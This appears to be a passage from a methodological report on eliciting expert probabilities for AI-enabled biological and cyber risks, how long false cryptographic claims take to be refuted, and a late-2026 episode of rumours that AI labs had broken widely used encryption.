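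The evidence for Cooke's method is weaker than it looks. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a comparison over 45 studies, in which Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 and beat both equal weights and the single best expert in 27. But the comparison used Cooke's own formula to score the forecasts, on the same questions used to set the weights. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites other work in which equal weights did about as well or only slightly worse. It also cites an argument that ten test questions are too few, since detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

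Related test questions are another problem. If all ten depend on how quickly AI improved last year, one surprise can make every range miss. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should have rejected 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% when the questions were related. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If ten questions carry only as much information as six, T for the worst expert in the table falls from 27.3 to 16.4, and the score rises from 0.000005 to about 0.001, which is about 200 times as high but still poor.

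### Test questions from both fields

Being well calibrated about cryptanalysis is weak evidence of being well calibrated about AI. If an organiser draws all the test questions from one field, they may give heavy weight to people who are badly overconfident in the other.

If the analyst mixes questions from both fields but reports only a total score, the total can hide poor calibration in one field. Suppose an expert answers five machine learning questions and five biology questions. Across the expert's four quantile ranges, the true answers fall 0, 2, 3, 0 in machine learning and 2, 1, 0, 2 in biology. The combined counts are 2, 3, 3, 2, which give a mediocre score of 0.10. Scored separately, the expert gets 0.74 in machine learning and 0.002 in biology. The chi-squared formula is rough with so few questions, but the gap is large enough to show that the expert's biology estimates deserve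 less trust.

A forecasting survey about Active Site's laboratory trial shows that knowledge of one field can be a very poor guide to a question that spans two. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, before the trial's results were out, how many novices would complete the core tasks.

| | Internet only | With AI models |
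|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on general subjects. The virologists knew far more about the work but did worst, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. Only 17 virologists took part, and the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant, so the result is a warning but doesn't justify leaving virologists out.

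The best test questions would be about the joining step itself. An organiser could describe a model's test scores and ask how novices using it performed in a finished but unpublished trial. For code-breaking, the organiser could ask how many ciphers with known weaknesses a new model broke in an unpublished benchmark run. Such questions are scarce, and laboratories with unpublished results could help by sharing them with organisers.

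### Splitting a joint question

When few people know both fields, an organiser can split the question into conditional parts and give each part to experts in the relevant field. An invented example of such a question is whether criminals will use AI to break a particular cipher in a widely used product before the end of 2028.

| Part | Who answers | Invented estimate |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027, criminals can use a model that passes a named code-breaking test nine times in ten | Machine-learning specialists | 40% |
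| If so, someone uses AI to find an attack on the cipher costing under $1 million per key | Cryptanalysts and machine-learning specialists | 10% |
| If both happen, criminals use the attack before the product's maker replaces the cipher | Security engineers | 50% |

Multiplying gives 0.40 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 2%. The event could also happen without the named model, because a weaker one might succeed by chance. If the cryptanalysts put that chance at 1% and the engineers' figure stays the same, this route adds 0.60 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.3%, for a total of 2.3%.

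The middle row joins the two fields, since its condition is about AI and its outcome is about ciphers. It still requires joint judgement, but dividing the question has reduced that judgement to one number that both groups can argue about.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues recommend splitting a step only until an expert can reasonably estimate its probability of success. Splitting it further forces the organiser to list particular ways of succeeding, which leaves out others that an expert judging the whole step might have allowed for. They leave a step whole if there is good data on how often it succeeds.

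### How the product goes wrong

The commonest mistake is to ask for each part separately and leave out the conditions. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI progress is fast, in which case each of three steps has a 90% chance of success, and an 80% chance that it is slow, in which case each has a 10% chance. Asked about any one step, a well-informed expert would correctly say 26%. Multiplying 26% by itself three times gives 1.8%. The true chance that all three succeed is

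0.20 × 0.9³ + 0.80 × 0.1³ = 14.7%,

about eight times as high. The steps succeed or fail together because they all depend on how good the models are. With the conditions included, the answers would be 26%, 65% and 86%, because each success is evidence that progress is fast, and their product is right.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current risk models assume the quantities they estimate are independent, and that this assumption is seldom justified. But an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Measuring every such link soon becomes impractical, because five quantities form ten pairs and ten quantities form 45. An easier remedy is to write two or three shared scenarios, such as fast and slow AI progress, and ask every specialist for probabilities under each one.

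Dependence can also make the combined probability too high. In the cipher example, an engineer asked without any condition might say there is a 90% chance that the product will still use the cipher in 2028. But the product's maker would hurry to replace the cipher once an attack became public. Using 90% instead of 50% in the last row would raise the combined probability from 2% to 3.6%.

Mismatched definitions distort the combined estimate as much as dependence does, even when everyone answers sensibly and the arithmetic is correct. Suppose the machine-learning specialists' 40% refers to a model that passes the test at least once in ten attempts, and they would give only 15% to one that passes nine times in ten. If the cryptanalysts had the more reliable model in mind, the product should be 0.15 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.75%. Each group should therefore explain the other's condition in its own words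 before giving a number. A few people should also estimate the whole question directly. If they say 10% and the parts give 2.3%, somebody has probably missed a route, a dependence or a difference in meaning.

### The 2025 forecast of biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, used conditional questions in the largest survey of its kind up to 2025. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters about a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. This includes epidemics caused by laboratory accidents as well as attacks.

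| Situation | Median expert's estimate of the annual risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting exam | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

The last two rows are the more useful pair for a regulator. They suggest the experts thought two safeguards could cancel most of the added risk. That conclusion holds even if all their estimates are too high or too low by the same factor.

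The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median participant expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched them by April 2025. Of the 46 experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Neither field is machine learning, which may partly explain the late forecast, but the generalists expected a similar delay. A test could answer this question, so an organiser didn't need to ask for a forecast.

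These estimates don't establish that the risk is now 1.5% a year. Suppose one person held both of the first two estimates, 0.3% as the baseline and 1.5% if the capability exists, and gave the capability a probability q. The baseline must average over the cases with and without the capability, so 0.3% can't be less than q × 1.5%, and q can't exceed 20%. If that person then learned that the capability had arrived, they should move to 1.5% or explain what was wrong with their conditional estimate. The published figures are medians over different people, so the bound on q applies only loosely to the group.

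Forecasters could reasonably have left their estimates unchanged. Those who thought the test was years from being passed may have pictured a far more capable model passing it, one that could also guide a novice through the laboratory work. When an ordinary 2025 model passed, it met the condition as written but perhaps not as they had imagined it. Parry and colleagues later asked a different panel about a slightly broader kind of outbreak in 2028, and the median was again 0.3%. Because the panels were different, we can't conclude that anyone failed to update, but the later figure gives no sign that forecasters had adopted the higher one.

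Forecasters thus underestimated how well AI would do on the written test and overestimated how well novices would do using it in a laboratory. A general tendency to overrate or underrate AI wouldn't explain both errors. Forecasters might instead have overestimated how well test scores predict practical success, which would be a mistake about the joining step.

### Turning benchmark scores into risk estimates

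SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk, has tried to estimate this connection directly. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes its pilot, which used a set of 40 hacking puzzles called Cybench. Cybench rates each puzzle's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers chose five puzzles, with times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours, and asked cybersecurity experts to suppose that each in turn was the hardest a model could solve. The experts then estimated the chance that a criminal group using the model would manage to create malicious software, assuming that the group's chance without AI was 25%.

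The experts put the probability at 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Only seven experts answered throughout the two-hour workshop, and the researchers removed answers from two who had misread the question. Participants asked whether the imagined model solved a puzzle once or every time. SaferAI's later method removes this ambiguity by specifying that the model succeeds more than nine times in ten.

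The experts worked in two groups, whose estimates diverged as the puzzles got harder. On the second-hardest, the remaining members of one group gave probabilities of 55% to 60%, and those of the other gave 33%. The more worried group thought that many criminals have limited skills and would gain a great deal. The other group thought that real malicious software involves many messy, connected problems and that solving tidy puzzles shows little about them. The disagreement is more useful than the average of about 48% because it points to the missing evidence, a trial of whether models that solve the puzzles help people with realistic work.

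A much larger exercise followed in December 2025, when Murray, Quarks and colleagues built nine models of cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each model combined the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the damage they do. Experts estimated the chance that each stage of an attack would succeed if the previous stage had. The researchers then sampled one expert's complete set of answers at a time, which kept each person's optimistic or pessimistic estimates together. This isn't possible when each part is given to experts from a different field, so the organiser needs to use shared scenarios instead.

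The estimates suggested that the AI of the time raised the expected damage in seven of the nine cases. But human experts supplied estimates for only one case, ransomware against smaller businesses, because the work was so heavy. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates, and only nine of the 43 people invited agreed to take part. For the other eight cases, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts. In the ransomware case, where they collected both kinds of estimate, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times as large as the simulated ones.

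AI seemed to reduce the damage in two cases, probably because the simulated experts sometimes gave narrower ranges than the baseline rather than because AI helped defenders. The narrower ranges lowered the average even when the experts expected little change. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The exercise is more useful for showing which assumptions drive the result.

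In an experiment described in the methodology paper, SaferAI gave a cybersecurity reviewer twelve probabilities and secretly falsified three, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This was only one reviewer working in his own field, but an organiser could usefully copy the method by planting a false joining step to find out whether a panel checks that step.

### Panels now at work

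At the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance discussed who should supply such estimates. They thought meaningful answers required people who know both AI and the field at risk, and that such people were very hard to find. Some thought skilled generalists could fill part of the gap, while others wanted to use simulated experts, as SaferAI had. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which uses language models for the same task, cites earlier work in which language models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's. Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity when a language model helps to judge how dangerous language models are.

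The Forecasting Research Institute has taken another approach, repeatedly asking the same panel of experts about AI progress. This builds up a record of which forecasts came true, which a one-off survey doesn't provide. After enough rounds, the short-term questions can serve as Cooke's test questions for the long-term ones, though good forecasts about next year don't guarantee good ones about 2040.

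### Adversarial collaboration

More discussion doesn't always lead people to agree. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 170 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts, discussed them in groups and could then revise them. The superforecasters and the experts still disagreed substantially.

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents agree in advance on a question that evidence can answer, and each states how every possible result would change their probability. A neutral person then runs the test, and the opponents publish the outcome together. Writing down the changes beforehand makes it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result. It also shows which questions aren't worth testing because no answer would change anyone's probability.

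The institute tried this on AI risk with 22 people, half worried and half sceptical. As Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group changed its estimate much. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030, but one of the best they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. The groups were much closer on a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, which the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the worried group 40%. The exercise showed that much of the dispute was about timing and that little evidence due before 2030 was likely to resolve it.

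A dispute about one laboratory skill or one cipher should be easier, because the evidence bears more directly on the question. The survey by Parry and colleagues came close to this format, although it didn't pair opponents. Participants said how different trial results would affect their estimates of a major outbreak, and 65 of them answered again after seeing the real result. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of estimates narrowed considerably, perhaps partly through conformity, since participants also saw one another's forecasts. But their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

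## How long refutations take and how to act before one arrives

Experts often have to give probabilities while other specialists are still checking the claim. Until the checking ends, an official may act on a false claim or ignore a true one, so it helps to know how long false claims usually go uncorrected. The refutation lag is the time between the publication of a false or overstated claim and the first public correction that shows the fault.

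### Four dates

A checker needs the first two of these dates to measure the lag. The other two show how long people may have kept believing the claim.

1. The claim first became public.
2. Someone made a specific objection that held up, by naming a faulty step or reporting a failed test.
3. The author, the publisher or the field's specialists accepted a correction.
4. The outlets that had spread the claim corrected it.

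| Claim | First public | First specific objection | Accepted correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning predicts civil wars better than older statistics (four papers) | 2016–2019 | 2019 for one, 2022 for the others | 2023, in a journal survey |
| A deep neural network forecasts aftershocks best | August 2018 | April 2019 | October 2019, in Nature |
| Schnorr's factoring method destroys RSA | 1–2 March 2021 | By 5 March 2021 | By specialists that spring, but not by Schnorr |
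| A quantum computer can break AES quickly | By 24 July 2022 | By 24 July 2022 | Withdrawn by 24 July 2022 |
| A 372-qubit machine could threaten RSA | Late December 2022 | 3–5 January 2023 | Failed test published in July 2023 |
| Chen's quantum algorithm solves lattice problems | 10 April 2024 | 18 April 2024 | 18 April 2024 |
| AI drives about 80% of ransomware attacks | April 2025 | Late October 2025 | Withdrawn by early November 2025 |
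| Simon's quantum algorithm solves a related problem | 6 August 2026 | 9 August for the proof, 15 August for the algorithm | Not by Simon as of 11 October 2026 |

Most of these dates involve some judgement. In *Another paper claiming to break RSA*, Gutmann (2021) noticed within a day or so that the online summary of Schnorr's paper didn't match the paper. That was a good reason for suspicion, but it didn't show a fault in the method. The starting date is also debatable, because Schnorr had been claiming since 2009 that his approach could factor numbers quickly.

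The table omits the fourth date because hardly anyone records it, and sometimes there is nothing to record. Aaronson's *The "JVG algorithm" is crap* refuted a supposed improvement on Shor's algorithm in one paragraph. The inventors of the supposed improvement had moved a calculation to an ordinary computer without noticing that it would take exponentially long there. Reputable science outlets had ignored the claim, but link-farming sites, which seldom publish corrections, had copied it repeatedly.

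Every list like this one omits errors that nobody has caught, which makes refutation look faster than it is. Suppose that, of 20 false claims, critics refute eight within two weeks and four more within a year, and the other eight remain unrefuted. The median lag among the refuted claims is under two weeks, but the median for all 20 is between two weeks and a year. To avoid this bias, a researcher would have to list claims on the day they appear and follow all of them, including those that turn out to be true.

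### Chen's lattice algorithm

Most of the encryption that NIST has chosen to withstand quantum computers relies on lattice problems being hard. On 10 April, Chen (2024) claimed in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* that a quantum computer could solve one of these problems in polynomial time, with the work growing only as a power of the problem's size. Within hours, a user named D P (2024) asked on NIST's forum whether the algorithm was valid and how serious a threat it was. Others started putting numbers from the standards into Chen's formulas, until Divesh Aggarwal replied that the most important thing was to check whether the result was correct.

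The cryptographer Smart worked out the consequences anyway in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE*, while warning that he was no expert on quantum algorithms. On 15 April he thought Chen's conditions covered one scheme for computing on encrypted data. Two days later, after a closer reading, he concluded that the attack didn't apply to that scheme or to the two main lattice standards. Aggarwal's advice was right for cryptographers, but Smart's analysis was more useful to someone running a bank's computers, because it suggested that even a correct algorithm would not mean replacing the standards immediately.

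A week after Chen's paper appeared, the quantum computing theorist Aaronson (2024) reported in *That IACR preprint* that he had asked the world's experts and that none was ready to give a verdict. Omri Shmueli had already published an objection, *A Note on Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, but Chen said it wasn't a problem. The algorithm had nine steps and used unfamiliar tools, and checking the paper took knowledge of both lattices and quantum algorithms. Hans Heum, who placed himself somewhere between the two fields, set up a discussion server for both groups, and 400 people joined in two days.

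On 18 April Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in the ninth step. Chen wrote that he didn't know how to fix it and withdrew the claim the same day. He thanked Wu and Vidick but didn't mention the server, so its contribution is unclear.

The press was slower to report both the claim and the error. The Quantum Insider published *Scientist Says New Quantum Algorithm Can Crack Key PQC Method* (2024) on 17 April, one day before the error came to light, and *Scientists Spot Mistake in Proposed PQC-Cracking Algorithm* (2024) on 20 April. Schneier added a correction to his post, *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* (2024), the same day.

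Similar claims have failed even sooner. A commenter on Aaronson's post recalled that a 2016 claim by Lior Eldar and Peter Shor seemed plausible for only a day or so before Oded Regev found the mistake. Moore and Young claimed to solve a closely related problem in *A Quantum Polynomial-Time Solution to The Dihedral Hidden Subgroup Problem* (2022), and Moore withdrew the paper after four days.

### When the proof fails before the conclusion

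A flawed proof can have a true conclusion, and in 2026 critics refuted a proof and its conclusion on different days. *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026) claimed a fast solution to a problem that earlier work had linked to lattices. Simon had invented one of the first quantum algorithms, so specialists took the paper seriously. *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* (fprox, 2026) reports that Simon submitted the paper on 3 August and that it appeared on ePrint, the cryptographers' preprint server, on 6 August.

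By 9 August Daniel Apon, a cryptographer at the defence company Anduril, had found a gap in one of the supporting results. Simon acknowledged an error in his first draft and rewrote that part. Several specialists still thought the algorithm might work and merely lacked a proof. On 15 August, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry (2026) proved in *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve DCP* that the algorithm discards information it would need to find the answer, so no better proof could show that it works. They released Lean code for the proof, and Bernstein (2026) drew attention to it the same day.

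In *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems*, the security consultant Ivezic (2026) predicted that checking would take months, but it took nine days. Simon's acknowledgements thanked leading specialists for discussions, and Ivezic rightly warned that this didn't mean they endorsed the result. One of them, Seyoon Ragavan, later co-wrote the refutation. In October Simon added a note about the refutation and posted a revised paper.

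Revisions can prolong a refutation because critics have to start again with each new version. In *So about that Quantum Lattice Thing*, Apon (2025) rebutted another lattice algorithm, by a researcher named Zhang. The first version of the algorithm required the answer in order to compute it. Zhang changed the paper, and Apon had to explain why the new version failed too.

### An error that came back

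Schnorr's method turns factoring into a search for short vectors in a lattice. Each useful vector gives a relation, which is a clue about the factors, and enough relations reveal them. *No, RSA Is Not Broken* (Schneier, 2021) rejected the claim on 5 March 2021, and specialists had already pointed to mistakes in the analysis by then. The mathematician Léo Ducas wrote a short program, *SchnorrGate*, to count the relations. In 1,000 trials at each size, it found 353 relations for a 10-bit number, 65 for a 20-bit number, and none for 40-bit or 400-bit numbers. In May, *Schnorr's Approach to Factoring via Lattices* (Ducas, 2021) called the general approach "a deep and brilliant idea" that doesn't seem to work.

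Schnorr wasn't persuaded. In July, his paper *Fast Factoring Integers by SVP Algorithms, corrected* (2021) repeated that the method "destroys the RSA cryptosystem" and said that factoring an 800-bit number would take 84 billion operations. A laptop could probably do that many in minutes or hours, so anyone who believed the figure could have proved it by factoring one of the public challenge numbers. A reader of Schneier's post had pointed out in March that Schnorr had not done this.

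In December 2022 a Chinese team built on Schnorr's factoring method by using a small quantum computer for the lattice search. They factored a 48-bit number with ten qubits and estimated that 372 qubits could threaten a 2,048-bit RSA key. IBM already had a 433-qubit machine. On 3 January, Schneier (2023) wrote in *Breaking RSA with a Quantum Computer* that the claim was "not obviously wrong", although most of the paper was over his head. He then added that the result depended on Schnorr's method, which failed at larger sizes. The next day he wrote that the technique probably wouldn't break RSA, and on 5 January he quoted Aaronson's emphatic rejection. Readers of the post can see how his view changed and when. Scientific American's *Are Quantum Computers about to Break Online Privacy?* reported complaints that the team admitted only at the end of the paper that the method's speed was unknown.

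A proper test did not appear until July. Khattar and Yosri (2023), in *A comment on "Factoring integers with sublinear resources"*, replaced the quantum computer with an exhaustive search, which gives the best results a perfect quantum computer could give at that step. Even so, their program succeeded at 70 bits but failed at 80. The Chinese team's rule of thumb is that a lattice of dimension *m* needs slightly more than 2*m*² relations. By that rule, the program found 96% of the relations it needed at 80 bits, 25% at 90 and 2% at 100. A longer run might therefore have succeeded at 80 bits, but the rapid decline after that is strong evidence against the claim about 2,048 bits. Larger lattices might do better, but they would need more qubits, and the method was attractive only because it needed few.

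Critics objected to the 2022 claim within about two weeks, partly because they knew the fault from 2021. But someone who tracks only the dates of each paper would miss that the same fault had been public for nearly two years and still misled a new research team and many readers.

### The withdrawn attack on AES

On 24 July, in the NIST forum thread *New quantum algorithm proposing polynomial time attack on AES*, a user called Doge Protocol (2022) asked about a paper that claimed a fast quantum attack on the full cipher. Six minutes later, another user replied that ePrint had withdrawn it. Within 50 minutes of the question, Xavier Bonnetain had explained that the algorithm used no special property of AES, so if it worked, it would break every similar cipher, which contradicts proven limits on such attacks. Nobody in the thread said when the paper first appeared, so we can't tell from it how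 long after publication the refutation came.

Checking the far less ambitious attack on seven-round AES took nearly a month because the researchers had to gain confidence in every step, while Bonnetain needed to find only one contradiction. A more ambitious claim is likely to contradict more established results, so an extravagant false claim is often easier to refute than a modest one.

### Slower cases outside cryptography

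In August 2018 Phoebe DeVries and three colleagues reported in Nature that a neural network with more than 13,000 adjustable parameters could predict where aftershocks would occur. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.85, compared with 0.58 for a standard measure of stress in the ground. In April 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo posted a paper showing that a model with two parameters did just as well, and Nature published their comment that October. The network's score was correct, but there was no longer any reason to think the problem needed deep learning. Critics alleged the same kind of fault, a missing simple baseline, in the dispute over Google's chip layouts, which has lasted for years.

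Rajiv Shah, a data scientist, raised a second problem in June 2019. Some earthquakes appeared in both the network's training data and its test data. This is a form of leakage, in which information from the test reaches the training data and makes a model look better than it is. Shah wrote that he had taken his concerns to Nature, which had decided not to publish them.

Leakage is common. In a 2023 survey, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University collected reports of it from 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. That total includes only papers in which someone had already found leakage. They also re-examined research on predicting civil wars and found four papers from 2016 to 2019 in which complex machine-learning models seemed to beat older statistical methods. Once they corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared. Other researchers had criticised one of the four in 2019,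 but Kapoor and Narayanan's analysis appeared only in 2022.

The ransomware claim came from researchers at MIT's business school and Safe Security, a company that sells security software. Their April 2025 working paper examined about 2,800 attacks and concluded that AI drove about 80% of them. An MIT article spread the figure in September. In late October the security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the paper claimed without evidence that almost every major ransomware group used AI, and that it even included malware that had been inactive for years. Marcus Hutchins, another well-known security researcher, also ridiculed it. By early November MIT had taken the paper down and said it was being revised. The refutation came about six months after the working paper but only several weeks after the article. Few people read working papers, so specialists may not see a claim they could refute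 until an article spreads it.

### Why some claims fall sooner

The next table groups the eight cases by whether someone made a specific objection within a month. The AES paper is in the fast group, although its posting date is missing. Whether a case has a given feature is partly a matter of opinion.

| Possible explanation | Fast cases with it (of 5) | Slow cases with it (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| The method was public | 5 | 2 |
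| The check was cheap | 3 | 2 |
| A community had a stake in the answer | 5 | 1 |
| The claim was exact | 4 | 2 |
| Refuting it brought recognition | 5 | 1 |

How easy a claim is to check explains surprisingly little about how long its refutation takes. Anyone could have tried a two-parameter aftershock model in an afternoon, but months passed before somebody did. Chen's paper was very hard to check, yet it was refuted in eight days. Publishing the method doesn't explain the difference either, since the aftershock and civil-war papers came with data and code and their refutations were still slow. Publishing enough to check may still be necessary for settling a claim. Nobody has settled the claims in "The Big Hack", because there is no board to inspect.

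The explanation that best fits these cases is that claims are refuted quickly when a community has a stake in whether they are true. Thousands of people build, sell or study lattice encryption, and they needed to know quickly whether Chen was right. But they also respect anyone who finds such an error, so these cases can't be used to separate the effect of having a stake in the answer from the effect of being rewarded for refuting it.

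Eight cases can't support much more than a guess. Even if they were independent, chance alone would put both of the cases without a stake among the three slow ones about 11% of the time. They aren't independent, because all five fast cases are about code-breaking and the same people keep turning up as authors or critics. Cryptographers may simply publish objections faster than seismologists do. A fair test would need slow and fast cases from each field, chosen before anyone knew how long the refutations would take.

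### A rule for the interval

An official can take a precaution now if

p × L > C,

where p is the probability that the claim is true, L is the loss that acting now would prevent and acting on the review date would not, and C is the cost of the precaution, including the cost of undoing it. The official should set the review date at the same time. Otherwise a temporary measure can last for years because nobody has the job of ending it.

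Suppose somebody claims that ordinary computers can break the cipher protecting a hospital's records. In this invented example, specialists give the claim a 2% chance of being true, and the hospital will review its decision in two weeks.

| Precaution | Cost | Loss from waiting two weeks, if the claim is true | 2% of that loss | Probability needed to justify acting now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List every system that uses the cipher | $10,000 | $2 million | $40,000 | 0.5% |
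| Add a second, unrelated cipher to the most sensitive archive | $30,000 | $3 million | $60,000 | 1% |
| Replace the cipher everywhere | $6 million | $20 million | $400,000 | 30% |
| Return to an older cipher with a known weakness | $1 million | $500,000 | $10,000 | None is high enough |

The hospital should take the first two precautions and wait on the third. The last column, C divided by L, often makes a precise probability unnecessary. Specialists who disagree about whether the chance is 2% or 15% would still recommend the same actions. But the precautions may prevent some of the same losses, so after taking one, the hospital should recalculate how much the next would prevent.

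Past failures alone can't justify a figure as low as 2%. Five claims of fast quantum algorithms for lattices or closely related problems, from Eldar and Shor in 2016 to Simon in 2026, ended in withdrawal or rebuttal. Even if those were the only five, and each had the same chance of success, that chance could have been as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. A lower estimate has to come from what specialists know about the problem and the paper.

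For a quantum attack, L over two weeks is usually small because nobody has a machine that could run the attack. Some precautions also protect less than they seem to. Ivezic advised companies not to pause their move to lattice encryption because of Simon's paper, since the older encryption they would keep is already vulnerable to Shor's algorithm. Many companies combine the new encryption with the old, so that an attacker must break both. This protects them if someone finds a way to break the lattice part on ordinary computers, but it gives little protection against Simon's attack, because a quantum computer large enough to run that attack could probably break the older part too. Ivezic recommended testing encryption based on other mathematics and recording the dependence on lattices as a risk, with a named owner and a review date.

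The fast cases suggest a first review after about two weeks for a prominent claim about encryption. For a machine-learning result in a field with few critics, several months may be more realistic, and the official may have to pay someone to check the result. The review should happen sooner if the claim is withdrawn, someone gives a working demonstration, or a specialist reports a specific fault.

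### What silence means

When no expert has refuted a false claim in its first few days, the most likely reason is that the experts are still reading. Nobody publicly identified the fatal error in Chen's paper until the eighth day, when two people found it.

How much silence means depends on what would have happened by now in each case. Let f be the chance that someone would already have refuted the claim if it were false, and c the chance that someone would already have confirmed it if it were true. If neither has happened, the probability that the claim is true becomes

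p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

These invented figures start from the hospital's 2%.

| Situation with no refutation or confirmation | f | c | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult proof, two days | 10% | 0% | 2.2% |
| Difficult proof, two weeks | 70% | 20% | 5.2% |
| Difficult proof, six months | 90% | 60% | 7.5% |
| Obscure paper, six months | 5% | 2% | 2.1% |
| Attack that anyone can run, two days | 80% | 90% | 1.0% |

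The longer a difficult proof goes without being confirmed or refuted, the more likely the claim is to be true, because critics need to find only one error, while supporters have to check every step. This happens slowly, though, and even after six months the hospital's figure is well below the 30% that would justify replacing the cipher. Six months without a response to an obscure paper is almost no evidence, since hardly anyone has looked at it. When anyone can run an attack, a lack of confirmation is evidence against the claim. A cryptographer confirmed the HAWK attack within hours of its announcement, so several days without a successful run would have been suspicious.

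An official can learn more from silence by finding out who has read the paper, how far they have got and whether they are free to speak. Some specialists may be bound by secrecy, and others may not want to criticise a colleague or a funder. If three people with the right expertise say they have checked all nine steps and found nothing wrong, that is much better evidence than a month of silence.

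## Reporting and reviewing a claim before the evidence is public

Critics can't look for errors in a paper they haven't seen. For several days in late November 2026, rumours spread that AI companies had broken widely used encryption, while the few people who had seen any evidence said little about it in public. Reporters had to decide what to print, and security staff whether to act, before outsiders could apply the checks that had ended earlier scares.

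### Two weeks in November

*Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic shared drafts of its lattice research with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. *Cryptopocalypse* (Recht, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff presented the results the same day at a conference at MIT, to an audience that included people from the cryptocurrency business.

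A run of AI proofs then made almost any rumour believable. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) described how, on 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that researchers had long treated as a warm-up for the P versus NP problem. These proofs did not imply that the systems had also broken a cipher, because VP ≠ VNP means that a certain calculation is hard, whereas breaking a cipher means finding that a calculation is easy.

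On 26 November, Aaronson wrote in another post that he was "virtually certain" the AI labs were "sitting on one or more bombshells" in cryptography. In that sentence, which Recht quotes, he mentioned multiple reliable sources but did not name a cipher or say how much computation an attack would take. Knodel writes in *How to Respond Not if but When* (2026) that Nature published a story the same day speculating about a potentially devastating breakthrough.

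On Friday someone posted a rumour that one of the companies had cracked 2,048-bit RSA. That afternoon Aaronson qualified his statement. *Every call* (Aaronson, 2026) uses an imagined phone call from a financial newsletter to separate what he had specific information about from what he had only heard rumoured. He had specific information that the labs would soon release a major result, which would not put any deployed system in imminent danger. He had only heard endless rumours of dangerous results, but he took them seriously, partly because many earlier rumours about AI and mathematics had turned out to be right. That record gives fair reason to believe that some result existed, but it does little to show which cipher the result concerned.

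The Guardian's story appeared the next day, under a headline that Recht quotes: "sitting on 'bombshell' revelations that could cause global chaos, experts believe". Aaronson had already publicly distinguished the harmless result from the dangerous rumours, but the headline didn't reflect this. The article itself was more careful, and Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, noted that it described rumours and acknowledged that no company had confirmed them. A day later, Otto left out that caveat and summarised the same article as having reported that the labs were sitting on significant findings.

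According to Recht, Elon Musk endorsed the RSA rumour on Sunday. The same weekend, a new panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) appeared online, with a list of eminent members and a link to a "forthcoming statement". Knodel notes that people took this sign of coordination as evidence of catastrophe.

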